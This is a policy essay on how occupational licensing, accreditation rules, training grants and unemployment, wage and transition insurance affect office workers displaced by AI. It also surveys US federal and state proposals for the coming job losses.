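Health care is the only large sector still adding many jobs, and most of its better-paid posts require a licence. Licensing helps nurses keep their jobs through a recession, but it also stops a laid-off bookkeeper from taking a nursing post, even in a hospital short of staff. Most displaced workers are in the bookkeeper's position and have to spend time and money on a licence before it can protect them.

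### How much a licence deters newcomers

*Occupational Licensing and Occupational Mobility* (Jackson, 2023) estimates how many people a licence keeps out of an occupation. Jackson, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, used the government's household survey to compare 12,004 people's occupations at two points 15 months apart, between 2015 and 2022. The study covers 54 low- and middle-paid occupations, such as barber and veterinary technician, and relies on the fact that states differ in which of these occupations they license.

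About 9% of workers in unlicensed occupations had moved there from another occupation over the 15 months. A licence cut the chance of entering an occupation by 2.2 percentage points, or 24%, but had no clear effect on how many people left.

That last result seems to conflict with *Occupational Licensing and Labor Market Fluidity*, by Morris Kleiner and Ming Xu, which found licence holders 24% less likely to switch occupations. The matching percentages are a coincidence. But people who get a licence may be those who would have stayed in their occupation anyway. When Kleiner and Xu allowed for this, they also found no clear effect on leaving an occupation, but they found that licences cut entry by 5.1 to 6.6 percentage points.

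Jackson found that fees, minimum ages and schooling requirements deter people from entering an occupation, while the number of exams makes no clear difference. Raising a fee by $1,000 in 1999 prices cut entry by 1.8 points, so the average fee of $188 would cut it by only about 0.3. Minimum ages and schooling requirements have larger effects, but a 45-year-old office worker already meets them.

For that worker the main obstacle is probably the time it takes to qualify. Jackson left out the measure of required education and experience because it was harder to tie to particular rules. In *How Occupational Licensing Requirements Affect Access to Middle-Skills Pathways*, a 2026 paper from the free-market R Street Institute, Joslin and McKenna cite research in which a licence's effect on entry doubled when it took a month or more to earn. They report that the average licence requires 362 days of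 education, one exam and almost $300 in fees.

Jackson's study also leaves out displaced workers, because everyone in it had a job at both points. Kleiner and Xu included people without jobs and found that licences kept them out too. Jackson's estimate also depends on the measure of licensing. It comes from state rules, and when Jackson used people's own reports of whether they held a licence, licensing seemed to increase entry. State rules are probably the better guide, since some people hold licences they don't need for their current job.

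### Who pays for a licence

In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2022) found that workers lose more from licensing than customers do, even though it raises pay. They compared occupations that some states license and others don't, such as opticians, who need a licence in Texas but not in Louisiana. Licensing everyone in an occupation raised wages by 15% and hours by 3%, but cut employment by 29%.

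Kleiner and Soltas also estimated that licensing reduced surplus, the combined gain to workers and customers from an occupation's work after costs, by about 12%. Workers bore 70% of the loss. Higher pay made up for only about 60% of the cost of their required training, which was mostly time they could have spent earning. Customers lost less because they valued the service more, which offset 80% of the rise in price.

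These are averages over all workers, many of whom trained when they were young. Someone who qualifies at 55 may collect the higher pay for only ten years, compared with 40 for someone who qualifies at 25, so the loss is probably larger for older displaced workers. Kleiner and Soltas also left the cost of changing occupation out of their model, and say that including it would strengthen their conclusion.

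*How State Occupational Licenses Affect Jobs and Salaries* measures licensing by counting the restrictions in state rules. It estimates that a 10% increase in restrictions raises hourly wages by 3.3% and cuts employment by 4.4%, with both effects concentrated in low-wage jobs.

This evidence does not show that states should stop licensing doctors. Kleiner and Soltas could study only occupations that some states leave unlicensed, and they found that customers valued licences more in occupations that more states license. Extrapolating that trend to occupations that every state licenses suggests that a licence raises what customers will pay by 50%, enough to make it worth having.

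Displaced workers who can't afford a licence may also earn less in unlicensed jobs when jobs needing similar skills require licences. Dodini (2024, *The Spillover Effects of Occupational Licensing*) compared similar workers in similar occupations on either side of state borders. Earnings were 1.6% to 2.3% lower where the share of licensed workers in occupations with similar skills was 10 percentage points higher. Dodini estimates that for every $1 workers gain from the licence in their own occupation, they lose $2.23 because of licences in other occupations.

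A likely explanation for the fall in earnings in other occupations is that employers can pay less when their workers have fewer places to go. A restaurant doesn't need to worry much about a waiter leaving to become a barber if that takes a year of training. Crowding, in which people who can't get into licensed work compete for other jobs, is a less likely explanation because it should have raised employment in those occupations, and Dodini found that employment fell. Changes in who does the work, such as lower average schooling, may account for about a third of the fall in earnings.

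### Robots, licensing and children's incomes

A 2026 R Street Institute article claims that reducing licensing requirements can offset more than 90% of the harm that automation does to workers' ability to move up the income ladder. The claim comes from research on industrial robots by Pradyot Sharma, Alicia Plemmons and Vincent Geloso.

The harm from automation is fairly well established. Berger's *Industrial automation and intergenerational income mobility in the United States* covers 722 local labour markets and reports that children from poor families, especially boys, were less likely to move up where robots had spread more. Heyman and Olsson's *Long-Run Effects of Technological Change* (2022) uses Swedish records to follow the children of workers exposed to robots in the 1990s, and finds that they had lower incomes as adults. Sweden licenses a smaller share of its workers than the United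 States does, so light licensing evidently doesn't prevent the harm altogether.

Sharma, Plemmons and Geloso combined data on robots with data on the incomes of children born in the 1980s in about 600 American commuting zones, which are areas where people live and work. They then compared states with strict and light licensing. In *Regulatory Burden Falls Hardest on the Poor*, published in The Daily Economy, Geloso writes that states with lighter licensing avoided between 49% and 85% of the harm. R Street gives a higher figure, 90%, and may have used another version of the working paper.

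Even Geloso's estimates leave a lot of uncertainty about how much lighter licensing helps. If robots cut a poor child's adult income by $1,000 a year in a state with strict licensing (an invented figure), the loss in a state with light licensing would be $510 under Geloso's lowest estimate of the benefit and $150 under the highest.

R Street also uses a comparison between states to predict what reform would do. States with light licensing may differ in other ways that help people recover, such as weaker unions, lower taxes or cheaper housing. Geloso's article begins with two imaginary islands, one with strict rules on hiring, wages, unions and licensing and the other with none. Real states often combine such policies too, so a study that looks only at licensing could attribute the effects of the other policies to licensing. States also seldom repeal licences, so few cases show what repeal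 does.

The study also measures how children fared decades later, which is weak evidence of whether their parents found work. Jackson's results support the view that licences may well have made it harder for factory workers to change occupation. The effect may not be as large for office workers displaced by AI, who have different alternatives.

### How accreditation limits places on courses

Many licences also require a course at an approved school. The system works roughly as follows.

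1. The US Department of Education recognises private accrediting agencies.
2. An agency inspects a college, or a single course such as nursing, and accredits it if it meets the agency's standards.
3. Students at an accredited college can get federal grants and loans.
4. State licensing boards admit people to many of their exams only if they have completed an accredited or board-approved course.
5. The board licenses those who pass.

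Someone who has learned the work outside an accredited course usually can't sit the licensing exam. A clerk who mastered the whole practical nursing syllabus with an AI tutor would still have to enrol in one.

The table uses Joslin and McKenna's figures for four occupations that are short of workers or soon expected to be.

| Occupation | Usual training | Who requires a licence | Median pay |
|---|---|---|---|
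| Practical nurse | 12–14 months, accredited course | Every state | $62,340 |
| Dental hygienist | 2 years, accredited course | Every state | $94,260 |
| Electrician | 4–5 year apprenticeship, or trade school | State or local government | $62,350 |
| Heating and cooling technician | 10 months at trade school, or apprenticeship | State or local government | $59,810 |

Accreditation also limits how many people can train at once. Standards for nursing courses require qualified teachers and supervised practice with patients, and many state boards let one instructor supervise only about ten students in a hospital. At that ratio, a college with six instructors can take about 60 students at a time. To admit 200 laid-off clerks, it would need about 14 more instructors, but experienced nurses can often earn more in a hospital than by teaching. American nursing schools already turn away tens of thousands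 of qualified applications a year.

A tuition grant doesn't help a clerk who can't get a place on a course. If AI displaced many office workers at once, they would compete for those places before they competed for jobs.

Some of these limits protect patients, but others may protect incumbents from competition. The Commission on Dental Accreditation, which approves dental hygiene courses, has long operated under the American Dental Association. The association's members employ most hygienists and compete with those who want to practise independently.

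The Trump administration has targeted links between accreditors and trade associations. Faegre Drinker's *Department of Education Proposes Sweeping Changes to Accreditation Regulations* (2026) describes the draft rules that a negotiating committee agreed in May. Accreditors would have to separate from related trade associations, even moving out of shared buildings. They could restrict access to a profession only with "clear and convincing evidence" that the public needs the restriction and that no milder rule would do. They also couldn't impose outright bans on short courses that produce comparable results.

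The U.S. Education Department released its final accreditation rule on 29 October. The rule largely keeps the agreed text and takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to Spitalniak's *Final accreditation rule sets the stage for system overhaul* (2026). It also lets new accreditors apply for recognition without first operating for two years. Since 1999 the Department has recognised only four new accreditors that can make a college eligible for federal student aid, according to The EduLedger's *U.S. Education Department Moves to Open Accreditation Market to New Competitors*.

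The rule governs accreditors and not state licensing boards, so it may help displaced workers less than it seems to. A new accreditor could approve a six-month nursing course, but graduates could sit the licensing exam only if their state accepted the course. Many states name particular accreditors or set minimum training hours by law.

### Why online courses still need a teacher

Displaced workers could study at home through online courses, which AI could make very cheap, but federal student aid depends on a course having a human teacher. The federal definition of distance education, which appears in the University of Pittsburgh's *Definitions Related to Distance Education* (2025), requires "regular and substantive interaction" between students and instructors. A course without it counts as a correspondence course.

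According to WCET's *RSI Refresh* (2021), regulators defined the key terms only in 2021. An instructor is a person with the qualifications that the accreditor requires. Substantive interaction means at least two activities from a list that includes teaching directly, giving feedback on work and answering questions about the material. It is regular if it happens on a predictable schedule and the instructor monitors students' progress and helps when they need it. An AI tutor can therefore do much of the teaching but can't be the instructor.

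Some correspondence students can get a limited amount of federal aid, although Hall (2026), in *AIMing for Innovation and Student Protections in College Accreditation*, says they can't get any. A college generally loses its access to aid if more than half of its courses or students are correspondence ones. These limits give colleges a strong reason to keep teachers involved.

Hall, who works at the centrist think tank Third Way, feared in April that the Department would loosen these definitions, which could have allowed colleges to list one instructor for thousands of students while software did the teaching. Faegre Drinker's list of changes doesn't include the ones she feared. But the existing rule sets no maximum class size, so, like a sign-off rule, it keeps a person involved but doesn't protect many jobs. An instructor who spends five minutes a week on each student could teach 300 students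 in 25 hours a week.

The rule probably raises the price of retraining, but it also protects students. Someone struggling with an online course often needs another person to notice, and without the rule colleges could collect federal money for little more than a software subscription. It might be fairer to judge courses by whether students learn the material, which licensing exams already measure in many occupations.

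### Workforce Pell

Since July 2026, Americans have been able to use a new kind of Pell Grant, the federal grant for students with low incomes, on short courses. Ordinary Pell Grants generally require at least 15 weeks and 600 hours. Workforce Pell covers courses of 8 to under 15 weeks and 150 to 599 hours, according to the New Mexico Higher Education Department's *Workforce Pell Grant Final Rule Fact Sheet*. Correspondence courses don't qualify. The state's governor and the federal education secretary must both approve each course.

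Pell Grants for short courses are modest. The largest ordinary Pell Grant was $7,395 for a full academic year in 2025–26, and students on shorter courses get a proportional share. For a 300-hour course, a third of the standard 900-hour year, a student could receive at most about $2,465, close to the average WIOA voucher.

According to HR Dive, a course must pass three tests to qualify for Workforce Pell money. At least 70% of students must finish, at least 70% of graduates must have a job by the second quarter afterwards, and tuition must not exceed the course's "value-added earnings", which are the graduates' median earnings minus 150% of the poverty line for a single person. In 2024, the amount subtracted was $22,590. If median earnings are $30,000, the college can charge up to $7,410, and if they are $25,000, it can charge up to $2,410. A course whose graduates earn less than $22,590 does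 not qualify.

The price test should stop colleges from charging a lot for courses that lead to badly paid work. But it ignores what students earned before, so it doesn't measure added value in the ordinary sense. A bookkeeper who used to earn $48,000 and now earns $35,000 as a phlebotomist has lost $13,000 a year, yet counts as having gained $12,410. The job test is easy to pass, since people leaving WIOA's programmes already meet it, and most of them had no training. A college could also pass it more easily by turning away people who look hard to place, such as clerks in their late fifties.

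The price test may also come too late for the first students, since the Department decided not to use a stand-in earnings test in the early years, according to Presidents Forum's *Workforce Pell Final Rule* (2026). After that, states must review their approvals at least every two years, as the American Institutes for Research's *Workforce Pell* explains. Governors choose which fields are in high demand, and two years could be a long time for a field that AI is changing.

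The bigger problem is that none of the courses in the table above would fit into 15 weeks. Workforce Pell is better suited to courses for truck drivers, nursing assistants and emergency medical technicians. People with a bachelor's degree but no graduate degree can get Workforce Pell but not an ordinary Pell Grant. A laid-off accountant with only a bachelor's degree could therefore get a grant for a 14-week course but not for the year-long one that leads to a practical nurse's licence.

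States could make more occupations accessible by requiring fewer hours of training. California requires 1,000 hours to become a barber, and only 200 of them cover health or safety, according to Joslin and McKenna. A 200-hour course would qualify for Workforce Pell and get a barber into work several months sooner.

### The case for cutting licences instead of paying for courses

The R Street Institute argues that governments should cut licences rather than fund retraining or redistribute income. It would leave private certifiers to vouch for workers, and customers could use or ignore the certification. Timmons and Clay Routledge of the Archbridge Institute, which also favours lighter regulation, argue that anxious people want protection and so support rules that make it harder to adapt.

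The best reason to consider removing a licence is that the occupation could then grow, which would create jobs as well as help people compete for them. If removal reversed the effects that Kleiner and Soltas found, an occupation with 71 workers would grow to 100, an increase of about 41%. It would also cost the government very little.

But the same reversal would cut wages by about 13%. The workers who gained would mostly be in occupations that only some states license, and few of those occupations are in health care, where most of the new jobs are. If AI shrinks many occupations at once, removing the licence requirement for work such as hairdressing will help only as long as demand for that work grows.

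Cutting licences is also compatible with retraining, since a person still needs to learn to install an air conditioner whether or not the state requires proof. R Street itself accepts that deregulation would probably need to come with changes to the safety net. FREOPP's *How Occupational Licensing Hurts the Poor and Holds Back Growth in America* suggests a more modest reform, which is to make licensing boards periodically justify each licence on safety grounds.

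### Safety, quality and fraud

Private certification works best when customers bear the risk themselves. If an unlicensed electrician wires a flat badly, a fire may spread to neighbours who had no say in whom to hire. Kleiner and Soltas give the similar example of passers-by at a building site, and note that their estimates leave out such harms. The estimates also leave out the possibility that customers wrongly think a handyman can do an electrician's job.

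Joslin and McKenna, who want fewer licences, accept that early licensing led to better service from doctors and midwives. They find much less evidence of benefits from the later growth in licensing. For example, stricter rules on dentists did not reduce patients' cavities or chipped teeth.

The exam may be the licensing requirement most worth keeping. It tests whether a person can do the work, and Jackson found no clear sign that exams put people off. A state could let anyone sit the exam, however they had learned, and keep compulsory training hours only for skills that an exam can't test, such as putting a needle into a vein.

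Loosening the rules on schools is riskier, because bad schools can easily exploit displaced workers. Corinthian Colleges, a for-profit chain, misled students about their job prospects before it collapsed in 2015. The government later cancelled $5.8 billion in debts owed by 560,000 of its former students. In *Accreditation Needs Reform. ED's Forthcoming Proposed Rule Misses the Mark*, written for the advocacy group EdTrust, Ha (2026) argues that the new federal rule would weaken accountability and increase political influence over colleges. Colleges will find it easier to switch accreditors, so some may look for a lenient one.

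But Corinthian was accredited, so accreditation is weaker protection than its defenders suggest. A compulsory course can even attract fraud, because people must buy it. In 2023 federal prosecutors charged people over a scheme that sold about 7,600 fake diplomas from three Florida nursing schools. The buyers needed a diploma to sit the licensing exam. The exam stopped most of them when the course requirement had not, but about 2,400 passed without having done the supervised practice.

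### Workers who already paid for their licence

Abolishing a licence also hurts people who have already paid to get it. Someone who finishes a two-year course a month before the state abolishes the licence then competes with people who never had to take the course. An older colleague whom the law exempted from the course loses much less. Kleiner and Soltas point out that such exemptions put the cost of licensing on later entrants, which helps explain why incumbents often support it.

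New York's taxi drivers show how badly workers can be hurt when a permit loses its value. Many borrowed heavily to buy a medallion, the permit to run a yellow cab, when it cost as much as $1 million. Prices collapsed after the city allowed Uber and similar companies to compete without medallions, and some owners went bankrupt. In 2021, after drivers went on hunger strike, the city agreed to help cut their debts. Unlike an ordinary licence, a medallion can be sold, and few licences cost nearly as much. But a state that wants more people in an occupation could expect less resistance if it compensated recent entrants, for example by cancelling their student loans.

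## What governments are asked to do to prepare

Cutting licences would cost governments very little. Most other proposals need public money or new restrictions on employers, and Brookings sorts them into four groups. Brakes slow automation. Steers push employers towards uses of AI that need people, and workers towards safer occupations. Buffers, such as unemployment benefits and training, soften the loss of a job. Shifts change how much people depend on paid work.

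### Brakes on automation

Some state laws limit how far AI can replace human workers. Illinois has its therapy law and another, passed in 2025, that forbids community colleges to use AI in place of teachers. The most widely copied law is California's, passed in 2024, which requires human judgment in sensitive decisions that software helps to make, such as whether a health insurer covers a treatment. Both Republican and Democratic states have passed versions of it. But as Brookings points out, relatively few people made these decisions in the first place, so these laws protect patients much better than jobs.

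Some state bills would require employers to assess the effects of new technology before they change core job functions. Others would bar employers from requiring workers to train AI on their own voice, art or music.

Governments could also try to slow job loss by taxing AI. Bill Gates suggested a robot tax in 2017 to slow automation and pay for retraining, and some newer proposals would tax tokens, the small units of text by which AI companies measure use. In a made-up example, suppose AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents and a bookkeeper costs $25 an hour. A 100% tax would raise the price of the AI to $1, and the employer would still save $24. The tax would have to reach 4,900% before the two cost the same. A modest tax would therefore save few jobs where AI is far cheaper than a person, though it could raise money to support people who lose their jobs.

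A single state also has trouble slowing automation on its own. An insurer that can't automate its claims office in one state may be able to do the work in another, much as the ribbon trade grew in Basel when the Holy Roman Empire banned the ribbon loom.

### Steering employers and workers

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills more valuable by expanding what workers can do. Software that helps an electrician find an unfamiliar fault would qualify, but software that replaces a claims clerk would not. They want governments to encourage pro-worker technology through procurement, taxes and research funding.

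One argument for changing the American tax system is that it favours machines over workers. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated that labour faced an effective tax rate above 25%, against roughly 5% for software and equipment after the 2017 tax cuts. An employer may therefore automate a task even when the machine is no better or cheaper than the worker before tax. Equalising the two rates would remove that incentive, but it wouldn't save jobs where AI is much cheaper.

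It's often hard to tell which uses of AI are pro-worker. A program that lets a nurse make diagnoses makes the nurse more valuable and the doctor less so. New York bills that would tax companies for replacing workers, or deny them subsidies, have a similar problem, because a company can let staff leave without replacing them or blame layoffs on weak sales. Since March 2025, New York has asked employers on its mass-layoff form whether automation was a cause, and hardly any said yes in the first year.

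Steering workers into particular occupations is less contentious. Brookings wants a coordinated effort to move millions of people into skilled nursing and the building trades, which are short of workers and less vulnerable to AI. That would require many more college places and apprenticeships, and most of the workers would need a licence.

Unions could steer employers too, but they represent just under 6% of private-sector workers, and the workers most exposed to AI are the least likely to belong to one. The Economic Policy Institute (2026), a think tank close to the labour movement, argues that blaming AI for unemployment and inequality distracts from employers' excessive power. Its preferred AI policy is stronger unions, better social insurance and low unemployment.

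### Training tied to employers: RAISE US

The largest new training effort is a private nonprofit, RAISE US. Gina Raimondo, a Democrat who was President Biden's commerce secretary, and Eric Holcomb, a former Republican governor of Indiana, launched it in June 2026. It started with more than $500 million, according to the Associated Press story *AI is plowing through the workplace* (Boak, 2026). It won more corporate funding in October, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026).

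RAISE US works with states and large employers instead of the federal government. Its first partner states are Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah, and its corporate partners include Bank of America, UPS and General Motors. It wants schools to work more closely with employers so that people train for jobs that exist. It is also exploring corporate tax changes that would reward companies for keeping people employed, and it has a $1 million partnership with the National Governors Association on state AI policy.

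The approach fits the evaluations, in which training did best when employers took part from the start. But the $500 million is small for a national problem, as WIOA spends about that much on training vouchers every year. At a hypothetical $15,000 per person, it would cover about 33,000 people. Divided among the 6.1 million workers whom Manning and Aguirre found to be both highly exposed to AI and least able to cope with losing their jobs, it comes to about $82 each.

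RAISE US will probably matter most for the evidence it produces. If its partner states chose trainees by lottery, they could find out whether the courses work. If they also varied the number of training places from town to town, as the French experiment did with job-search help, they could find out whether trainees were taking jobs that would have gone to other local people.

Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation are among the organisation's main partners. They have an obvious reason to prefer training workers to slowing or taxing AI. The training may still be good, but a government shouldn't treat their support as a substitute for its own plan.

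The US Department of Labor and the National Science Foundation propose spending up to $224 million on as many as 56 state and territory hubs, or $4 million each, according to Digital Watch's *US agencies launch national AI workforce initiative*. The hubs would widen access to AI education, tools and training. This may help people use AI in their current jobs, but it would do much less for people who have lost their jobs.

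### Singapore's training credits

Singapore has run a national training scheme, SkillsFuture, since 2015. It gave every citizen aged 25 or over a S$500 credit for approved courses. In 2024 the government added S$4,000 for everyone aged 40 or over, which they can spend only on courses more closely linked to jobs. Since 2025 people over 40 who take certain full-time courses can also claim half of their previous income, up to S$3,000 a month, for as long as two years. American training vouchers don't replace lost income, and most mid-career workers can't live without pay for a year.

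Singapore's SkillsFuture program has had mixed results. About half a million people a year have taken courses it supports, a large number for a country with about 3.7 million citizens. But the share of residents doing any training rose to about half around the pandemic and then fell to about 41% in 2024. The early SkillsFuture credit was also exploited by criminals, including a syndicate that stole nearly S$40 million through fake claims in 2017.

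Attendance doesn't show whether a course led to a better job. Singapore's unemployment has also stayed low throughout SkillsFuture, so the program hasn't operated while many occupations were shrinking at once.

### Unemployment insurance

The United States could expand unemployment insurance faster than any other buffer against job loss, because every state already runs it. Most states pay benefits for up to 26 weeks, and a few for as little as 12. Either limit is shorter than the time it takes to qualify as a practical nurse.

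Many unemployed people never receive unemployment insurance. Almost 75% of potentially eligible people didn't apply in 2022, partly because the rules confused them and the application was complicated, according to *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* from Equitable Growth, a Washington think tank that studies inequality. During the pandemic, Congress temporarily covered self-employed and gig workers, and the share of unemployed people receiving benefits rose to as much as 88%. Low coverage is therefore partly a policy choice, which Congress could change again.

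Third Way proposes a national minimum benefit, wider eligibility and automatic triggers that would extend support when layoffs rise. Triggers work well in a general slump but could fail to extend support when job losses are concentrated in a few occupations. If 15,000 office clerks lost their jobs in a state with 3 million workers and 4% unemployment (invented figures), unemployment would rise only to 4.5%, which might not trigger an extension. A trigger based on layoffs in each occupation would detect such losses, but states would need better data to use it.

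The insurance also mostly excludes people who have never held a job, because benefits are based on past earnings. So it offers little to the young graduates whose employment has fallen most in exposed occupations. Equitable Growth says governments should close this gap before the next big disruption, whatever causes it.

*Solidarity Insurance for AI* (Hertel-Fernandez, 2026) proposes that unions administer jobless benefits and retraining. In Denmark and Sweden, funds linked to unions already pay unemployment benefits, which has helped to keep union membership high there. American unions would have to build such a system almost from nothing in most of the private sector.

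### Wage insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when someone finds work, even if the new job pays far less. Wage insurance starts at that point and replaces part of the difference for a limited time.

Trade Adjustment Assistance covered half of the fall in pay for workers aged 50 or over who took a new job paying less than about $50,000 a year. The payments lasted up to two years and were limited to $10,000 in total. A bookkeeper who went from earning $48,000 a year to $35,000 as a phlebotomist would lose $26,000 over two years. Half of that is $13,000, so the bookkeeper would get the $10,000 maximum, a little under 40% of the loss.

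Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive studied this version in *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024). They compared workers who were just over 50 when they lost their jobs, and so could claim it, with those just under 50, who couldn't but should otherwise have been very similar. The older group was more likely to be working in the first years after the layoff and earned more in total over the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. Hyman and colleagues concluded that the programme paid for itself even on conservative assumptions.

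An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose wage insurance gets a worker back to work 15 weeks sooner. The government saves $400 a week in other benefits, or $6,000, and collects about $2,500 in tax on the extra wages. If it pays out $8,000 in wage insurance, it gains $500. But if half of the people who claim would have found work as fast without it, the average benefit savings and extra tax fall to $4,250 per claim, and the government loses an average of $3,750. Hyman and colleagues' result therefore depends on how many people the payment gets back to work sooner, which could differ for younger workers or office staff.

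The programme was also small. If wage insurance gets some people hired sooner at the expense of other applicants, a comparison around age 50 would mostly miss those applicants' losses. Wage insurance also pays nothing to someone who can't find a job, so it best suits a situation where displaced workers can find jobs, but at lower pay. Brookings reports that Anthropic has proposed a form of it.

### Transition insurance

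The economist Robert Litan has argued for insuring displaced workers' wages since at least 2001, when he and Lori Kletzer proposed paying them half of their lost earnings, up to $10,000 a year. The payments would have ended two years after the layoff, so anyone who found work quickly would have collected for longer. In *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era*, Litan presents his current plan, transition insurance, as a new way to protect workers from disruption by AI.

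Whether any such plan is affordable depends mostly on how many people claim at once. Suppose the average claim is $15,000 (an invented figure). One million claims a year would cost $15 billion, or about $94 for each of the country's 159 million payroll jobs. Ten million would cost $150 billion, or about $940 a job, at a time when the number of jobs was probably falling. An ordinary insurer relies on most customers not claiming in the same year. A government can borrow to get through a bad year, but not indefinitely if the losses are permanent.

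### Shifts away from depending on a wage

*Resilient by Design*, by the economist Ioana Marinescu, proposes longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance for workers displaced by AI, together with a small cash payment to everyone, funded by a tax on the digital sector. If AI displaced most workers, temporary help would run out before they found other work. The government would therefore increase the cash payment if work became scarce across the economy.

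Even a universal payment of $100 a month to each of roughly 270 million adults would cost about $324 billion a year, several times what states pay in regular unemployment benefits in an ordinary year. Most of the money would go to people who still had jobs. The advantage is that people who lost their jobs would not have to prove why.

Other proposals would give people a share of the profits from AI. Anthropic has proposed a capital account for every American, and OpenAI has discussed a public wealth fund. An account that pays 4% a year would need $250,000 to produce $10,000 of annual income, so accounts would have to start growing long before people needed to live on them. A shorter working week would spread the remaining work among more people, though employers would hire more staff only if there were enough work.

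Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, called in The American Prospect (2026) for a mass public employment programme, paid for by AI, to deal with unemployment that could match the Great Depression's. If each job cost $60,000 a year including overheads (an invented figure), a million jobs would cost $60 billion a year. Unlike retraining, such a programme adds jobs directly, and a government could use it for work that nobody currently pays for.

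### Which measures suit which future

The right mix depends on how many occupations shrink and whether licences keep people in protected work. The last column below assumes licences do, so most displaced workers come from unlicensed office jobs.

| Measure | A few occupations shrink | Many shrink at once | Licences hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training tied to employers | Works best, because other employers are hiring | Too few openings, so trainees crowd each other out | Useful if it pays for the whole licensing course |
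| Unemployment insurance | Helps, but may run out before a long course ends | Reaches the most people quickly | Helps the office workers who lose their jobs |
| Wage insurance | Works well if the new jobs pay less | Little use to people who find no job | Helps people who can't get into licensed work |
| Cash for everyone | Goes mostly to people who don't need it | Helps even those who never find work | Goes partly to people with secure jobs |
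| Public jobs | Usually dearer than help into existing jobs | Adds work, at a high cost | Could employ people who lack a licence |
| Legal brakes | Can protect a chosen occupation | Hard to write for every occupation | Add little for licensed workers |

Unemployment insurance is the only measure that does reasonably well in all three columns. Training does much better in the first column than in the second, which is a problem for any government that centres its plan on it. Even if licensing rules stay in place, governments still have reason to prepare, because displaced office workers will need other jobs.

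### Acting now or waiting

Almost everyone in this debate accepts that nobody knows how fast AI will displace workers, but they draw opposite conclusions from this. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* (November 2026) says the uncertainty is no excuse for failing to help workers today. *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't* (2026), from the National Employment Law Project, an advocacy group for low-paid workers, likewise argues that policymakers can act without knowing the scale or pace of job losses.

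The best argument for preparing early is that governments build systems slowly. When the pandemic struck in 2020, Congress added a flat $600 a week to unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computers couldn't work out a percentage of each person's previous wage. As a result, many low-paid workers received more than they had earned in their jobs. The Government Accountability Office later estimated that fraud in unemployment benefits during the pandemic came to between $100 billion and $135 billion. If modernising the computers cost $5 billion and would save $50 billion in the next mass layoff (invented figures), the work would be worth doing if the chance of such a layoff were above 10%, whether or not AI caused it.

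The case for waiting is strongest for large new programmes. The Argument's *Don't get fancy with your labor market fixes for AI* finds no mass disruption so far. It adds that the evidence on young workers has become less clear-cut, because their employment began to fall immediately after ChatGPT's release, probably before many firms were using it. A programme designed now might help the wrong people, or train workers for an occupation that AI then takes over.

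Michael Solon of the conservative Hudson Institute and Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, oppose new programmes on principle. They argue that earlier efforts to help workers through such transitions did little for them, raised costs for everyone else and could idle millions of people. Their criticism of standard retraining has merit, and Trade Adjustment Assistance reached too few people. But their argument is too sweeping, because the workers that programme did reach earned more for years afterwards, and its wage insurance got people back to work sooner.

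The Argument and NELP agree that governments should strengthen unemployment insurance instead of inventing new programmes. The Economic Policy Institute's *A pro-worker AI policy playbook* would help people who lose a job for any reason, which avoids the need to establish the cause, as Trade Adjustment Assistance required. Marinescu's insurance for workers displaced by AI would need such a test, and employers have little reason to help workers pass it.

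Under several proposals, governments would prepare now and spend later. *Addressing the U.S. Labor Market Impacts of Advanced AI*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, recommends collecting frequent data on how firms use AI and designing adjustment assistance that could grow if needed. Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, in a July 2026 paper that models the federal debt under several AI scenarios, particularly value policies that would work in most of those scenarios. Anthropic (2026) ties its proposals to how large the disruption turns out to be.

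Waiting for a trigger is probably the best approach for buffers, provided that legislators agree on the triggers in advance, so that no new vote is needed during a crisis. It works less well for brakes and capital accounts, which lose much of their value if governments wait. For example, a law can't easily bring back a department that a company closed two years earlier.

### Where American legislation stands

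Congress hasn't agreed on a plan. In June 2026, Brookings described Washington as mostly at an impasse over AI and jobs, with training at the centre of the Trump administration's policy. Workforce Pell, one of the measures already in force, pays for short courses regardless of why someone needs one.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November 2026 elections and take control in January 2027. Bills that the current Congress doesn't pass by then will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. These include Senator Kelly's bill to expand unemployment benefits and retraining, and the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs caused by AI. The reporting bill may be the easiest to pass, since it costs little and members of both parties support it. Its weakness is that it relies on employers to say honestly why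 they dismissed people.

Ron Wyden, a Democratic senator from Oregon, was drafting a bill in May to give extra income support to people who retrain after losing their jobs to AI, according to The New York Times' *The Federal Safety Net Isn't Ready for Artificial Intelligence*. Wyden is the senior Democrat on the Senate committee that handles unemployment insurance, so the new majority should make it much easier to get a hearing. Passing an expensive bill would be harder, because most bills need 60 votes in the Senate and President Trump could veto whatever got through.

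The states may therefore move first. New Jersey legislators have introduced bills for a "right to retraining", and New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, has set up a commission of business leaders, unions and experts to recommend ways to protect workers. Brookings has urged the 36 states that elected governors in November to start similar planning. New York's bills to tax companies that replace workers, or to deny those companies subsidies, will lapse at the end of December unless they pass.
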